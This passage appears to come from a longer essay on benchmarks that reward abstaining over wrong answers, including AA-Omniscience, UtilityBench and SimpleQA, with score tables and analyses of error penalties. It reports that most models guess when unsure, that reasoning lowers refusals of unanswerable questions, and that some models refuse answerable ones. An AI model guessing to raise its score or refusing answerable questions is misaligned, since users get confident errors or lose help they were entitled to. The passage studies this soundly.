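Artificial Analysis built its own test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience*, on this principle (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models get no search tools. They are told to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but they are not given a numerical confidence threshold.

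The headline score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the error penalty is 1. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. A second measure, the *hallucination rate*, is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not fully correct.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues mention this as a limitation of the score, but it is at least as much a criticism of the other 33 models. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, their users would have been better off with no answers.

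On the older question set, the top score reported by Artificial Analysis rose from 4.8 at launch to 43 by August 2026, when Claude Fable 5 led. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on this version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The shares of correct, wrong and other responses can be calculated from the published accuracy, scores and hallucination rates. Selective accuracy here leaves out partly correct answers.

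| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2025 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
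| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Most of the improvement from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5 came from knowing more. Correct answers rose by 29 points, while errors fell by only 9. When Fable 5 didn't give a fully correct answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time.

Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but makes less than a quarter as many errors. If the remaining responses are all abstentions, Carbon has the higher average score when *t* is above roughly 0.35, which corresponds to an error penalty above about 0.5. With the same responses and a penalty of 3, Carbon would average about 0.45 per question and Fable 5.1 close to zero. At a penalty of 9, Carbon would average about 0.17 and Fable 5.1 would average below −1.

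Four leading models scored lower at penalties of 3 and 9 than they would have by abstaining on every question, but that finding does not hold for every model released since. A selective accuracy of 93% on hard questions would have scored higher than abstaining on all of them at either penalty. The comparison is loose, because the questions differ and Artificial Analysis does not state a penalty in its prompt.

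The hallucination rate is easy to misread on its own, because a model can get a very low rate by answering almost nothing. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the current list, 4%, but it is not among the top three for the overall score, which implies that it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. On the older question set, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

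A model's general ability also does not predict how it will do. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scores well below the frontier on most tests, did better on their index than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which are more capable overall.

AA-Omniscience now also counts towards a headline ranking, Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability. In version 5.0 of the index, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on this test contributes 10% and the *non-hallucination rate*, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, another 5%. A model with 60 correct answers, 20 errors and 20 abstentions out of 100 would get 6 points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding hallucination, a total of 8.5. If it guessed on the last 20 questions and got 5 right, it would get 6.5 points for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucination, so its total would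 fall by 2 points. None of the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues surveyed penalised guessing in this way, though a single index does not change the incentives everywhere.

### Questions that no one could answer

AbstentionBench covers a different reason to abstain. Its questions contain false premises, leave out necessary information or have some other flaw, so the right response is to decline, ask for clarification or correct the premise. More training data would not make them answerable. Lei and colleagues built UtilityBench from 7,500 of these questions and 7,500 answerable ones from 17 other tests, which cover subjects including law, medicine, mathematics and coding.

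The tests covered 20 models, with a hint that refusing was allowed and with extended reasoning turned off. The published results are accuracy on the answerable questions, the refusal rate on the others and the overall answer rate. The remaining shares can be calculated from these.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
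| GPT-5 | 61% | 25% | 14% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 22% | 3% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70% | 18% | 12% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62% | 16% | 23% | 92% |

On the answerable half, GPT-5.6 Sol answers about 20 more questions per 100 than Gemini 3.6 Flash, getting 13 more right and 7 more wrong. About two thirds of the extra answers are therefore right, so Gemini scores higher on these questions only if *t* is above about 0.66. That threshold is much higher than on SimpleQA, where a reward of 0.076 was enough to favour the model that abstained more. On the unanswerable half, Gemini makes up for its fewer right answers by answering only 8% of the questions, compared with 38% for Sol.

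Lei and colleagues score both answers and refusals with a measure called *UtilityAUC*, which runs from 0 to 1. It uses the penalties for errors and unnecessary refusals described earlier, and gives 1 point for a correct answer or a justified refusal. They rank a model's responses by a score, replace the lowest-ranked with abstentions, average the points over every possible cut-off and rescale the result. For the 20 models, the ranking score recorded only whether the model had answered or refused, because confidence estimates were hard to obtain. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC, at 0.82, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.73, slightly less than the older GPT-5. The order of the models barely changes when the penalty for an unnecessary refusal is anywhere from half a point to 4 points. When it reaches about 8 points, models that answer more begin to overtake the cautious ones.

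In these tests, extra reasoning made models less likely to refuse questions that have no answer. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna raised its accuracy on answerable questions from 61% to 77%, but its refusals of unanswerable ones fell from 79% to 63%. Three other models changed in the same direction, with refusals of unanswerable questions down by between 9 and 24 points. The AbstentionBench paper reports the same weakness in its subtitle, "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions".

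The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Without the hint, all four models that Lei and colleagues tried answered more than 70% of the questions, although refusal was the right response to half of them. The hint improved UtilityAUC for all four. Telling models to consider the risk of an error before answering gave mixed results and worked less well than the plain hint for three of the four. Since models do not see UtilityBench's penalties, this is some evidence on the objection about real users. Models that can respond to a stated penalty may still be poor at working out how serious an error would be.

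The models do seem to have information about their own reliability that isn't fully reflected in their choices to answer or abstain. In a separate test on 3,000 of the questions, Lei and colleagues asked five models to state their confidence and ranked the responses by that confidence instead. UtilityAUC rose for all five, by 0.03 to 0.065. A developer could use stated confidence to decide which answers to show.

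### Why the missing mass stays hidden

A model's rate of errors and abstentions on such a test is not an estimate of the missing mass *M*, because test-makers choose their questions, while *M* concerns questions drawn at random from the same source as the training data. If Gemini 3 Pro fails on 29% of SimpleQA, it does not follow that 29% of facts were missing from its training data.

Test-makers do not choose these questions at random. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which describes a cleaned-up version of the test, its makers first selected questions that were difficult for GPT-4 and later filtered some of them for difficulty against newer models. Jackson and colleagues also filtered for difficulty. Suppose 500 of 10,000 ordinary questions concern facts a model has never seen, so *M* is 0.05. The model fails all 500, plus another 500 about facts it has seen but forgotten. If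 a test-maker keeps only the questions the model fails, half of the resulting test concerns unseen facts. A different filter would give a different share, with *M* still at 0.05.

Without search tools, Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of AA-Omniscience v1.1 correctly. Unless it guessed or inferred many of those answers, at most about a third of the test's questions can be about facts that its training data lacked. This limit doesn't apply to the questions in the training source or those that users ask.

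Published questions can also end up in training data. SimpleQA has been public since October 2024, so later models may have been trained on its answers. There is little sign of this for AA-Omniscience v1.1, since 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

As in the experiments on rewards and filters, a model may fail on a question because the fact was missing from its training text or because it was learned and then forgotten. Forgetting probably explains a large share of the failures on AA-Omniscience. Its facts come from published sources, and fewer than 2% of the questions in the original set depend on information first available in 2025. Most of the answers were therefore public before developers trained the newest models, though the training text may not have included them.

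Abstentions are just as ambiguous. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to guess on SimpleQA, its accuracy rose by 9 points, so it had been abstaining on a fair number of questions it could answer correctly. To distinguish facts that were absent from the training data from facts the model forgot, someone would have to search that data for the answer to each question, as Kandpal and co-authors did when they counted the documents relevant to quiz questions. Only the developers could do that for most of the models in these tests.
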